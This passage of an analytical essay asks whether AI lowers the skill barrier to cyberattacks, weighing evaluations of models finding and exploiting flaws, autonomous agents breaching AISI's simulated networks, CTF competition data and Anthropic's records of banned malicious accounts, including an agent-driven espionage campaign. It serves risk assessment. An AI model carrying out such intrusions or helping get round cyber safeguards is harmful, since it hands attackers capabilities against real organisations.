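The most direct statement about unskilled people comes from Anthropic. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that engineers at the company with no formal security training asked the model to spend the night looking for flaws that let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, and had a complete, working exploit by the next morning. Finding a new flaw of this kind used to be work for experts.

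Carlini and colleagues don't say how many engineers tried this or how many of the overnight attempts failed. The engineers are also unusual novices, because they write software for a living, know how to direct Anthropic's models and work alongside some of the people who test those models for security. Their experience suggests that some of this work no longer requires security training, but it doesn't show that someone who has never programmed would succeed.

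The rest of the evidence makes the statement easier to believe. Anthropic's researchers searched for unknown flaws by giving the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability in the program. They report that it found almost all of the flaws without further human help. If this prompt works for a security expert, it should also work for an engineer.

Mythos Preview was also much better at writing exploits than Opus 4.6. In an earlier experiment, Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Firefox's makers had already patched these flaws, so the experiment tested how well the models could write exploits, not whether they could find new flaws.

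Searching for unknown flaws in well-examined software costs much more than solving RAND's challenges. Carlini and colleagues ran the model about a thousand times on one operating system, for just under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. A company or a successful criminal group can easily afford the full search, but the cost is a real obstacle for a teenager. An attacker who is content with known flaws avoids this expense.

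A novice also has to know which of a model's reports to believe, and this would have been a serious problem in the 2025 experiment on browser extensions. Anthropic had human experts check 198 of Mythos Preview's reports, and the experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of them. Most of the flaws in the 2026 work were of a kind that existing tools can confirm automatically, which gives an agent quick and reliable feedback. An agent may do worse on flaws that are harder to check.

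### How much of a jump was it?

An outside assessment is useful because Anthropic had a commercial interest in Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models develop exploits. On this measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

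Some early comparisons had found the two models nearly equal. Epoch AI gives two reasons for this. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, meaning the best models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them.

Epoch AI found less evidence of a jump in the ability to discover flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities on record at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The increase coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with up to $100 million in model credits from Anthropic for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.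 Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools.

In the 2024 study, GPT-4 was good at exploiting flaws once it had a description, but poor at finding them. Anthropic reported the opposite pattern for Opus 4.6 in early 2026, describing it as far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The difference in targets probably explains most of this. The 2024 flaws were mainly in websites and small open-source projects, where a description can give an attacker most of what they need. Modern browsers have several layers of protection, which an attacker who knows about a flaw must still get past.

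An AI that is better at writing exploits may matter more to a novice than one that is better at finding flaws. Most attackers already have more known, unpatched flaws than they need. Script kiddies used to need a better programmer to write the exploit, but an agent can develop and run one on demand. Sperisen and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon.

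### A network without a planted route

Designers build practice targets with a weakness that the agent can find and exploit, but a real network may not have one. A model may also have seen the solutions to published challenges during training. This is partly why Carlini and colleagues turned to previously unknown flaws, which a model couldn't have memorised.

AISI tried to remove the planted route in its hardest range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it over five months, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the security design. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into the simulated network without human help.

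GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

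The agents received only an objective. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that they formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this on its earlier ranges. The agents also combined what they learned from different systems. This is full collation, including the hard step of fitting general knowledge to a particular target. In 2025, models often failed at this last step and fell back on generic strategies.

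AISI lists a good many reasons for caution:

- A misconfigured router gave the agents a better starting position than the designers had intended.
- One of Windows' protective features was off, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small and had no real users, no cloud services and none of the old equipment that accumulates in a real company.
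- The goal was narrow, namely to recover one administrator's credentials.

The misconfigured router matters most, because it let the agents skip part of the attack. Although the designers planted no route, the network was less secure than they intended. But accidental misconfigurations are common in real networks too, and the designers had missed this one despite an expert review. Old equipment and real users would probably have given the agents more weaknesses to find, so the network's simplicity may have made the test harder in some ways.

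In other tests, AI agents still fail many challenges. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on challenges that involve real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. A novice who delegates to GPT-6 Astra would therefore still fail at most of the medium and hard challenges, and could do little to help the agent when it got stuck.

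AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It notes that a person steering the agent might have improved the results, but all 23 finished runs succeeded, so little could be improved on this task except speed and cost.

### Targets that don't respond

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no human or AI defender investigated alerts, disconnected compromised machines or changed stolen passwords. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower were easier still, because they had no defensive tools and did not penalise agents for setting off alarms.

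Whether a target is defended matters a great deal for agents, because much of their strength comes from trying again. A failed attempt costs a few cents on a passive target but may reveal the attacker on a defended one.

Suppose each action carries a 2% chance of an alert that leads defenders to throw the intruder out. An expert who needs 40 actions then has a 45% chance of finishing unnoticed, while an agent that takes 200 actions to reach the same goal by trial and error has a chance of less than 2%. These numbers are invented, and real alerts are much less regular, but they illustrate how an agent that always succeeds on a passive range could almost always fail against active defenders.

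Some evidence suggests that agents are noisy. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a June benchmark study from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, agents could change their methods to get past a machine's defences but still left warning signs. They also missed hidden parts of the target, struggled with long sequences after the first break-in and varied a lot from run to run. The later models that solved Zero Energy are more reliable, but nobody has shown that they are also quiet. However, agents on the older AISI ranges had no reason to be careful, so those results don't show how quiet an agent could be if its user asked it to be.

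AISI has said it is working on tests with active defenders, like those Sperisen and colleagues called for. These tests will be expensive, and their results will depend on how good the defenders are. AI may also help defenders, an effect that tests of attack alone don't measure. An agent that watches a network at night could respond much faster than a human team that reads the alerts in the morning.

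A passive range may be fairly realistic for a small organisation where nobody monitors the network. After the April tests, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access to the network. Gaining that access is one of the jobs left for the person, because the older ranges started after the attacker had already got in. In Zero Energy, the agents began with a connection to the network but no login details. A novice who wants to attack a particular company still has to get into its network, or let the agent try. Someone willing to attack any company can choose one that has left something exposed.

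Ranges without defenders have also stopped being useful for tracking progress. AISI has a separate set of narrower tasks, on which it compares models' success with the time human experts need. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task models could complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than this trend. AISI couldn't tell by how much, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and the newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

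### Restricted and public models

The strongest results come from models that a novice couldn't have used in the same form. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The public version of GPT-6 Astra has those safeguards on. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round them, it refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

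Zero Energy shows what the technology can do without safeguards. RAND's retest is better evidence of what an ordinary person could do in spring 2026, because it used models that anyone could pay for. Its result was less impressive, since Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but it shows only part of the capability already on sale.

Available models soon catch up with restricted ones. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 to give defenders time to repair important software. Within a month, GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Epoch AI later judged the final version of Mythos Preview to be much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, so defenders had a longer head start than it seemed in May, but it was still only a matter of months.

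Open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, also narrow the gap. Their developers can't monitor how people use them or withdraw them after release. In July 2026, AISI compared two of them with earlier closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It found them 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The stronger of the two, GLM-5.2, matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

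RAND's challenges resemble AISI's narrow tasks more than its ranges, so an open model could probably have solved many of them by the summer of 2026, although RAND used only Claude models in its retest. An open model would also have cost less. AISI estimated that a full-length range run cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the weaker of the two open models.

In response to the Zero Energy results, the NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". How long organisations have to prepare depends partly on how quickly open models catch up. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If open models remain 4 to 7 months behind, people will be able to download one of similar ability between about March and June 2027. However, AISI warns that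 its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the sudden jumps of April 2026, so a comparable open model could take longer to arrive.

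## Whether beginners or experts gain more from the same tools

Once a capable model is on sale or free to download, experts can use it as easily as beginners. A beginner who gains a lot from AI may therefore end up as far behind the experts as before. Two hypotheses make opposite predictions about this gap.

AI may narrow the gap between beginners and experts by giving beginners what experts already have (the skill-levelling hypothesis), or widen it because experts choose better goals, notice wrong answers and know what to do when an attempt fails (the skill-rewarding hypothesis). The subject's breadth favours levelling, since experts have already gathered much of the knowledge that a model offers. RAND's trial also leaned towards levelling. On the easiest attack chain, novices gained 18 percentage points and technical participants gained 5, though chance could explain the difference.

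### When each hypothesis should hold

Suppose a person can complete a task without AI with probability u, and that when they can't, they succeed with AI with probability q. With AI, their chance of success is u + (1 − u)q, so AI adds (1 − u)q. AI can narrow the gap between beginners and experts because experts have a high u, which leaves little for AI to add. If experts also have a higher q because they use the same tool better, that increases their gain.

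In this table of invented numbers, q is 40% for the beginner and 60% for the expert in the first row, 5% and 30% in the second, and 80% and 85% in the third.

| Task and tool | Beginner, without and with AI | Expert, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar task, chatbot | 10%, then 46% | 80%, then 92% |
| Hard task, chatbot | 1%, then 6% | 20%, then 44% |
| Hard task, capable agent | 1%, then 80% | 20%, then 88% |

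On the familiar task, the beginner gains 36 percentage points and the expert only 12. On the hard task with a chatbot, the expert gains 24 points and the beginner 5, because even the expert usually fails without help, and the expert is much better at using the chatbot. With the agent, the beginner again gains more, because the agent needs so little direction that the expert is hardly any better at using it.

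Who gains more also depends on the measure. On the hard task with a chatbot, the beginner's chance of success rises sixfold and the expert's only 2.2 times, even though the expert gains more percentage points. The expert also ends with the higher chance of success in every row. AI can therefore help beginners most even if the most dangerous attackers are experts with AI. The beginners' final chance of success is the relevant figure for estimating how many people can attack a small company, but anyone defending a difficult target has more reason to worry about the experts'.

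The formula assumes that AI's chance of success doesn't depend on why the person failed. But models will often fail at tasks that experts fail at, so the real gains for experts are probably smaller than the formula implies.

### Reading an unfamiliar program

Software reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its original source code, often to look for flaws. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 self-described novices with 24 self-described experts. Each person examined two purpose-built programs of similar difficulty, and the researchers chose at random which one came with help from an AI model. Participants could pick from several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

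Afterwards, participants explained in writing how someone could retrieve the program's hidden string. Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8, and the "understanding rate" was this score divided by the minutes spent. The novices' average rate rose from 0.04 points per minute without a model to 0.07 with one, an increase of about 98% before rounding. The experts averaged about 0.08, and the model made no significant difference to their rate. Basque and colleagues conclude that novices with a model reached expert levels.

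This is the clearest experimental evidence for levelling, but it has limits. The study detected no difference between novices with a model and experts, but a group of 24 is too small to establish that they were equal. The rate also rewards speed. Someone who earns 3 points in 40 minutes has a slightly higher rate than someone who earns 5 points in 70, but understands less of the program. And the novices had two years of reverse-engineering experience on average, so they were already more skilled than a person with no security training.

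The model helped most with parts of the programs that other people had already documented. Thirteen functions (small sections of a program that each do one job) used standard, published algorithms, and models gave 85% of these a correct name, compared with 66% for people. On the other 37 functions, models named 57% correctly and people 65%. Basque and colleagues call the first difference significant, although they print its p-value as 0.4, presumably in error. Experts with a model worked through some of the standard functions up to 2.4 times faster, but took at least three times as long on two custom ones. This fits the argument from breadth, since knowledge of published algorithms is scattered, and a novice may not have come across it.

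The gain also varied a lot from person to person. Five of the ten people who did best with a model were novices, but so were nine of the ten who did worst. Nine of the top ten tended to ask the model all their questions about a function when they first opened the function, which suggests that they used the model for initial orientation and then did the rest themselves.

In the reverse-engineering study, previous experience with language models made no measurable difference, whereas Tang and colleagues found that it made a large difference at their university competition. The tools may explain this. People in the reverse-engineering study mostly right-clicked on a function and chose a prompt that the researchers had written, and they used the free-form chat for only about 5% of their requests. They rarely had to work out what to ask, which one beginner in the university competition had described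 as the greatest limitation.

### Two answers from one competition

In November 2025, the practice site Hack The Box ran a three-day competition called NeuroGrid, with 36 challenges in nine subject areas. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Of these, 87 AI teams and 441 human-only teams solved at least one challenge.

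| Teams compared | Solve rate of AI teams relative to human teams | Speed of AI teams relative to human teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

News reports drew opposite lessons from these results. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) focuses on speed, while Help Net Security emphasises that the advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams. Hack The Box covers both in its press release, saying that AI levels the playing field but that weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams.

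Slower solve times don't mean that AI hindered the weaker teams, because these times, like the completion times in RAND's trial, cover only those who finished. For example, three weak teams might attempt the same challenge. Without AI, one solves it in two hours and the others never do. With AI, the first team takes one hour and the others take five and six. The median solve time rises from two hours to five, although every team did better. Solve rate is therefore more informative for weaker teams, while speed is more informative for strong teams, which would solve most of the challenges anyway.

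The 3.2 figure also overstates the difference. Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that very few teams solved. If AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and human teams solve it 20% of the time, and the rates for another are 4% and 0.5%, the average ratio is 5, but the AI teams solve only 2.1 times as many challenges overall. Among the NeuroGrid teams that solved at least one challenge, those with AI solved 27% of the challenges and those without solved 16%, a ratio of 1.7.

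A ceiling effect explains part of the narrowing at the top. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. If strong human teams already solve 60% of the challenges, no tool can give a ratio above 1.7.

The results by difficulty partly match the invented p^k illustration. AI teams solved 42.6% of the very easy challenges and 20.1% of the easy ones, while human teams solved 19.1% and 5.9%. The difference shrank from 23.5 points to 14.2 while the ratio grew. Hack The Box's average ratio peaked at 3.89 on medium challenges, then fell to 2.97 on hard ones, which the simple version of the argument doesn't predict. There were three challenges that no AI team solved, and each counts as a ratio of zero. If those challenges were hard, they would explain at least some of the fall.

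### Teams that chose their own tools

NeuroGrid's results can't establish that AI caused any of these differences, because teams chose whether to enter with AI. The AI side attracted people who build agents. One of them, 0ca (2025), describes in *Neurogrid CTF* a prize of $50,000 in AI credits for the top three teams. 0ca's agent came fifth, though 0ca only launched it, watched for when it stopped, and encouraged it to try something new when it gave up. This result is much better evidence of what the agent can do than of what AI does for an ordinary player.

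More than half of the human teams solved nothing, and some may hardly have tried. If the people who entered with AI were more committed on average, the comparison overstates AI's effect. Some of the supposedly human-only teams may also have secretly used AI, which would make the effect look smaller. The players were also not criminals, whose own accounts of using AI are a separate kind of evidence.

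Comparing skill levels is also difficult because Hack The Box grouped teams by their final ranking, which already reflects any help they got from AI, so a mediocre team with an excellent agent could count as elite. If the top 5% means the top 5% of each side, the elite AI group contains only six teams. To find out who gains more, researchers would have to measure skill beforehand and assign AI at random within each skill level.

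A 2026 competition for companies' security teams has the same limitation. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* counts 54 teams with a registered AI agent, including 17 of the top 25 (68%) and 16 of the 75 teams ranked 26th to 100th (21%). Agents may have lifted teams into the top 25, or the best teams may have been quicker to adopt them. Hack The Box accepts that the association doesn't prove cause. Agent accounts earned only 4.6% of all points, though human players could have used chatbots through their own accounts.

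Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* notes that the people who brought agents least needed help. Skilled people can therefore also gain more from AI because they are more likely to use it. Even if an agent would help a weak team more than a strong one, the gap between them grows if only the strong team uses it. This effect may fade as agents become easier to install, and we can infer little from it about attackers who are already looking for a short cut.

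### Learners with identical scores

*Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examines results from 2021 to 2026 in picoCTF, a Carnegie Mellon University competition that tens of thousands of students use each year. In 2021, the top team finished 5,150 points ahead of the team in 50th place. By 2025 the gap was 1,500 points, and in 2026 it was zero because the top 50 teams all solved every challenge.

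Identical scores don't mean that the teams had become equally skilled, because a test that everybody passes can't show who is better. The teams still differed in speed. Of those ranked 6th to 50th, 18% finished within a day, while the rest needed up to ten days.

The results of less successful players are better evidence for levelling. Between 20% and 26% of active first-time participants solved at least one hard challenge in 2021, 2023 and 2024, and nearly half did in 2026. Across all participants, the solve rate on hard challenges roughly tripled, from between 5% and 7% to above 18%. Among teams ranked 6th to 50th, it rose from 81% to 100%. The field as a whole had by far the larger proportional gain, but the strong teams gained more percentage points (19 against about 12) and still had a much higher solve rate.

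Kearns and colleagues infer AI use from the timing and the sudden increase in speed, without having observed who used it. The median time before anyone solved a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes in 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. They considered and rejected easier challenges, leaked answers and more talented entrants as explanations. Leaked answers, for example, usually produce a later cluster of solutions among weaker players, which did not happen here. AI seems by far the most likely explanation, but the data can't distinguish beginners who learned from a chatbot beforehand from those who let an agent do everything.

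Among returning players whose second competition came before AI tools were widely available, 84% improved their percentile rank, compared with 41% of those who returned after 2023. The later group may have relied on AI and learned less. However, a percentile is relative to everyone else, so returning players can become more skilled and still drop in rank if newcomers improve faster. Kearns and colleagues take both explanations seriously.

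Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, similarly find that AI has opened the competitions to newcomers who would once have got stuck, while making competition results a poor guide to ability. That is a serious problem for teachers and employers. It matters less for estimating the risk of attacks, because a criminal can keep using AI during an attack, and the attack does the same harm whether or not the criminal has learned anything.

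### What an expert adds to an agent

Tang and colleagues' university competition allows a more direct comparison between people and agents. While the students competed, many with a chatbot, the researchers ran agents on the same challenges using the same models. The best agent, a proprietary one with Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points in about four hours of running time, at a cost of roughly $95 in model use. That score would have placed second among the human teams. Claude Code with the same model scored 4,600, which would have placed third.

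The agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, which helped them. Still, most teams scored lower than an agent running on a model that the students could also use. Tang and colleagues attribute this largely to the students' poor prompts. An agent removes much of the advantage experts have in writing prompts.

After the proprietary agent failed five challenges, its developers retried them with a person watching. They solved two more, which raised the agent's score to 5,700 and put it in first place. In one case, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a graphical display, which its system didn't have. A person with reverse-engineering experience told it to read the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking more widely through the program.

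Anyone able to run the agent could have earned most of those 5,700 points, and expert guidance added the last 800. Beginners therefore seem to gain more from the agent, although experts still finish with a higher score. But nobody tested a beginner on the same five challenges. An attentive beginner might have noticed that the agent was stuck, but probably wouldn't have known what it should do instead. The developers also knew their own agent unusually well. Agents have since improved a lot. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two have beaten AISI's hardest cyber range, so an expert may now have less to add on university challenges.

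The best evidence that skilled users get more from AI comes from outside security. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task from the transcript, and a session counted as a verified success if it achieved its aim and there was hard evidence of this, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices still reached a verified success in 4% of cases and experts in 15%. Novices also abandoned 19% of troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

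Anthropic compared sessions involving similar work of similar value, so experts' choice of tasks doesn't fully explain the gap between them and novices. But the expertise ratings may be partly circular, since a user whose session is going badly can look like a novice. More importantly, nobody did the same tasks without AI. Experts reached a higher final level with an agent, but they would presumably have done better without one too, so the figures don't show that they gained more from it.

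Most of the difference was between novices and intermediates, and deep expertise added little. People in other occupations had a verified success rate of 26%, close to the 30% for those in software jobs, which suggests that understanding the problem matters more than being able to program. If the same is true of attacks, a beginner who learns a modest amount about security could get most of an expert's advantage in directing an agent.

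Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied how 20 professionals worked with AI. Experts more often divided up the task, steered the model and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often copied, delegated and checked its output only superficially. However, people who worked in ways that preserved their understanding tended to complete less of the task. An attacker who cares only about the result may therefore be better off delegating everything, provided there is another way to detect mistakes.

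### Telling a false finding from a true one

A beginner may be unable to tell whether a reported vulnerability exists. In the reverse-engineering study, 20 of the 96 written explanations contained a misunderstanding, ten with a model and ten without, so using a model didn't make mistakes more common overall. But Basque and colleagues found three cases in which people described a nonexistent vulnerability that a model had suggested. These people spent more than three times as long as average on the functions involved.

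Asking the model to find vulnerabilities was also associated with a lower understanding score. The model may not be the cause, since people may have asked when they were already lost, and they used this feature only 34 times. EURECOM, a French engineering school that took part in the study, says models misled people in about 20% of sessions. That figure seems to include all 20 misunderstandings, half of which occurred without a model. Models invented three vulnerabilities in the 48 sessions that used one, a rate of about 6%. EURECOM adds that experts often followed false leads too.

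The participants could only read the programs, not run them. Outside the study, someone who suspects a flaw can usually test it by running the program and seeing whether it misbehaves. Verification was therefore harder in the study than it usually is, and the results may understate what a beginner could do with a working copy of the program.

In picoCTF, some participants' agents found made-up answers on websites that claimed to have the solutions, and submitted them without checking. Kearns and colleagues learned where these answers came from through participants who wrote in, some to contest their disqualification. The platform could easily recognise a false answer, but submitting one still had consequences.

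An expert's judgement matters more when failed tests are risky. Suppose a model reports ten flaws, of which two are real. A beginner can't tell them apart and tests them in random order. An expert rules out six of the false ones by reading them, which leaves four to test. If failed tests carry no risk, both will find a real flaw, and the expert only saves some time. If each failed test has a 30% chance of exposing the tester, the beginner finds a real flaw unnoticed about 50% of the time and the expert about 82%. Failed tests carry little risk on practice systems or on software that an attacker can install at home, but they can expose an attacker on a monitored company network.

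An agent can do much of this testing itself, which helps beginners most because they can judge the fewest reports on their own. But testing can only expose false findings. If the model misses a flaw and reports that the program is safe, a beginner has nothing to test, while an expert may suspect an omission and look again. A working exploit also doesn't show whether the victim has noticed the intrusion, and a beginner may not find out until it is too late to leave.

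## What recorded misuse shows about low-skilled attackers

Unlike volunteers in a trial, criminals enter the record only if somebody notices them. An AI company may spot a suspicious account, a researcher may find a careless attacker's server, or criminals may discuss their work on a forum. Each route misses many attackers, and different ones. There is also no control group, so we usually can't know what a given attacker would have managed without AI. But these cases involve real attackers with their own motives and real targets, which no trial can offer.

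### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched the summaries to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 steps of an attack.

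The median account used Claude for 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues write that such breadth might have indicated a well-resourced and technically mature operation five years ago. If so, the argument from breadth predicts this, since the model would be supplying knowledge that attackers once had to collect themselves or hire others to provide.

However, the number of techniques an attacker uses is a poor measure of what they know, because one program can perform several catalogued techniques. Before AI, people who bought ready-made tools also used many techniques without understanding them. Guru and colleagues give no figure for attackers five years ago, so it's hard to say how unusual 16 techniques would have been then.

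The 832 accounts also weren't typical of all those Anthropic banned, because each had activity detailed enough to match to the catalogue. Somebody who asked two questions, got nowhere and gave up probably isn't among them. This selection removes many unsuccessful beginners and raises the median.

The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves of the year, although Claude became much more capable over that time. Better models apparently didn't lead people to attempt a wider range of techniques. People may have got further with the same ones, but the counts only cover what they used the model for, not whether it worked.

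### Risk scores and technical skill

Anthropic gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points were for the threat the person posed, including how clear their intent was and how skilled they seemed. Up to 35 more were for how much the model could contribute to the harm, with more points for interfaces that can automate work. The last 30 were for actual or potential consequences. Claude graded technical skill based on each person's prompts and use of tools.

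Guru and colleagues took the skill points out of the score and found that skill correlated with the rest of it at only 0.28. The number of techniques correlated with the score at 0.27. Squaring these correlations shows that skill accounted for about 8% of the variation and the number of techniques for about 7%. An attacker's apparent skill was therefore a poor predictor of how dangerous Anthropic considered the account.

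This is probably the best evidence in the analysis for a lower skill barrier. If unskilled people can do nearly as much harm as skilled ones, skill should predict risk poorly. But there are other reasons to expect a weak correlation:

- Claude's grades must be noisy, because an expert who types short, lazy prompts can look like a beginner. If half of the variation in the grades were noise, a measured correlation of 0.28 would correspond to a true one of about 0.40.
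- The most skilled attackers are probably better at avoiding a ban, or use models that Anthropic can't monitor. That leaves a narrower range of skill in the data, which also weakens a correlation.
- The score includes potential harm, so a beginner who asks for something terrible and fails can still score highly.

Guru and colleagues have no equivalent figure from before AI, so it is unclear whether the link between skill and risk has weakened or was never strong by this measure.

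### The rise from 33% to 56%

Anthropic rated 33.5% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues report that more people of low and middling skill were using Claude during live operations, which only a much smaller, high-risk group had done before. They conclude that attackers are moving towards riskier activities without having to become more skilled, but accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

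Better detection could in principle explain the whole rise in the share of riskier accounts, from 33.5% to 56%. Suppose Anthropic caught 300 low-risk accounts and 151 riskier ones in the first half, which gives 33.5%. If it then became about two and a half times as good at catching riskier accounts, and no better at catching low-risk ones, it would catch 384 riskier accounts and 300 low-risk ones. The share would then be 56%, even if people used Claude exactly as before. That improvement would be very uneven, so better detection probably isn't the whole explanation, but the analysis gives no detection rates to check this against. Anthropic has since adjusted its detection to catch more of the highest-risk accounts, which will make later figures even harder to compare.

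The scoring may also have contributed. Part of the score depends on how much the model can help, so the same request could score higher with a newer model. The increase in danger would be real, but it wouldn't mean that different people were attacking.

Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches used eleven months of the same data, so its findings on attackers' use of AI do not independently support Anthropic's.

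### Preparing an attack and carrying it out

Claude helped 69% of the banned users prepare for an attack by developing tools or other capabilities, but only 54 users (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all banned users.

The pattern resembles RAND's human trial, in which chatbots helped novices most with the first questions of an attack chain. The pattern could mean that models were less useful later in an attack, or that few people got far enough to need them. Some may also have switched to ordinary tools after breaking in.

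One group reached the maximum score of 100. It ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, and it used Claude for 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did. The group stood out because it had a system that let Claude Code carry out many stages of the attack by itself, while people chose the goals and directed the final removal of data. Building that system presumably took considerable skill. So in 2025, the most advanced use of agents that Anthropic had found came from a capable group, not novices. By the following summer, anyone could download a system that did much of the same work.

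### What criminals told each other

Hughes and colleagues, from the universities of Edinburgh, Strathclyde and Cambridge, studied criminal forums and reached a very different conclusion, that AI mostly helped people who were already skilled. They found that beginners got little from it compared with ready-made scripts. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* reports that the team's message to industry is "don't panic yet".

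The study draws on a database of more than 100 million posts, only a small part of which concerned AI. A keyword search of discussions that began after the release of ChatGPT found 97,895 threads from November 2022 to 10 December 2025. The researchers analysed 3,203 of these by hand, and one researcher read over 20,000 further discussions.

A language model chose 2,603 of the 3,203 threads as relevant to coding with AI, and the rest came from random samples. About a fifth of the model's choices were irrelevant. The model also put 106 threads into a category for people whom AI had helped past a barrier. That count would have been useful here, but the model miscategorised threads so often that the researchers discarded its categories. The study's conclusions about beginners therefore rest on the researchers' reading, without a reliable count to support them.

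They found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability, and no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded with the chatbots that criminals sell to each other. People who benefited mostly saved time on ordinary programming. One forum user explained that people who don't understand basic code can't tell which part has broken and will struggle even to ask the model to fix it. The weaker students in Tang and colleagues' university competition had the same trouble.

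### Ready-made scripts as the alternative

Hughes and colleagues argue that technical skill wasn't the main obstacle to most cybercrime, because criminals can buy or download what they need. Running the business is harder, particularly finding customers, collecting money and avoiding detection on a large scale. AI had made more difference in spam, fraud and fake social media accounts, where criminals already relied on automation.

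The availability of attack scripts is a serious objection to the argument from breadth. A beginner without AI doesn't have to collect sixty pieces of knowledge alone, since a script may contain most of them, which leaves less for a chatbot to add. AI should still help when no script fits the target, but a beginner who will accept any victim can look for one the script works on.

The objection applies less to a capable agent, which may need less from the person than many of the scripts do.

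The absence of success stories is also less reassuring than it seems, because somebody with a profitable method has a reason to keep quiet, and a beginner whose agent can do everything has little need to ask strangers for help. Hughes and colleagues reason that if AI had made beginners more capable, the forums would contain boasts, guides and a trade in tools. That is sensible, since they did find people sharing methods for AI-written spam. But as agents improve, forums may become a worse place to look for the people who benefit most. Some newcomers will still visit, since many come for company and status as well as knowledge.

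### A closer look at 163 conversations

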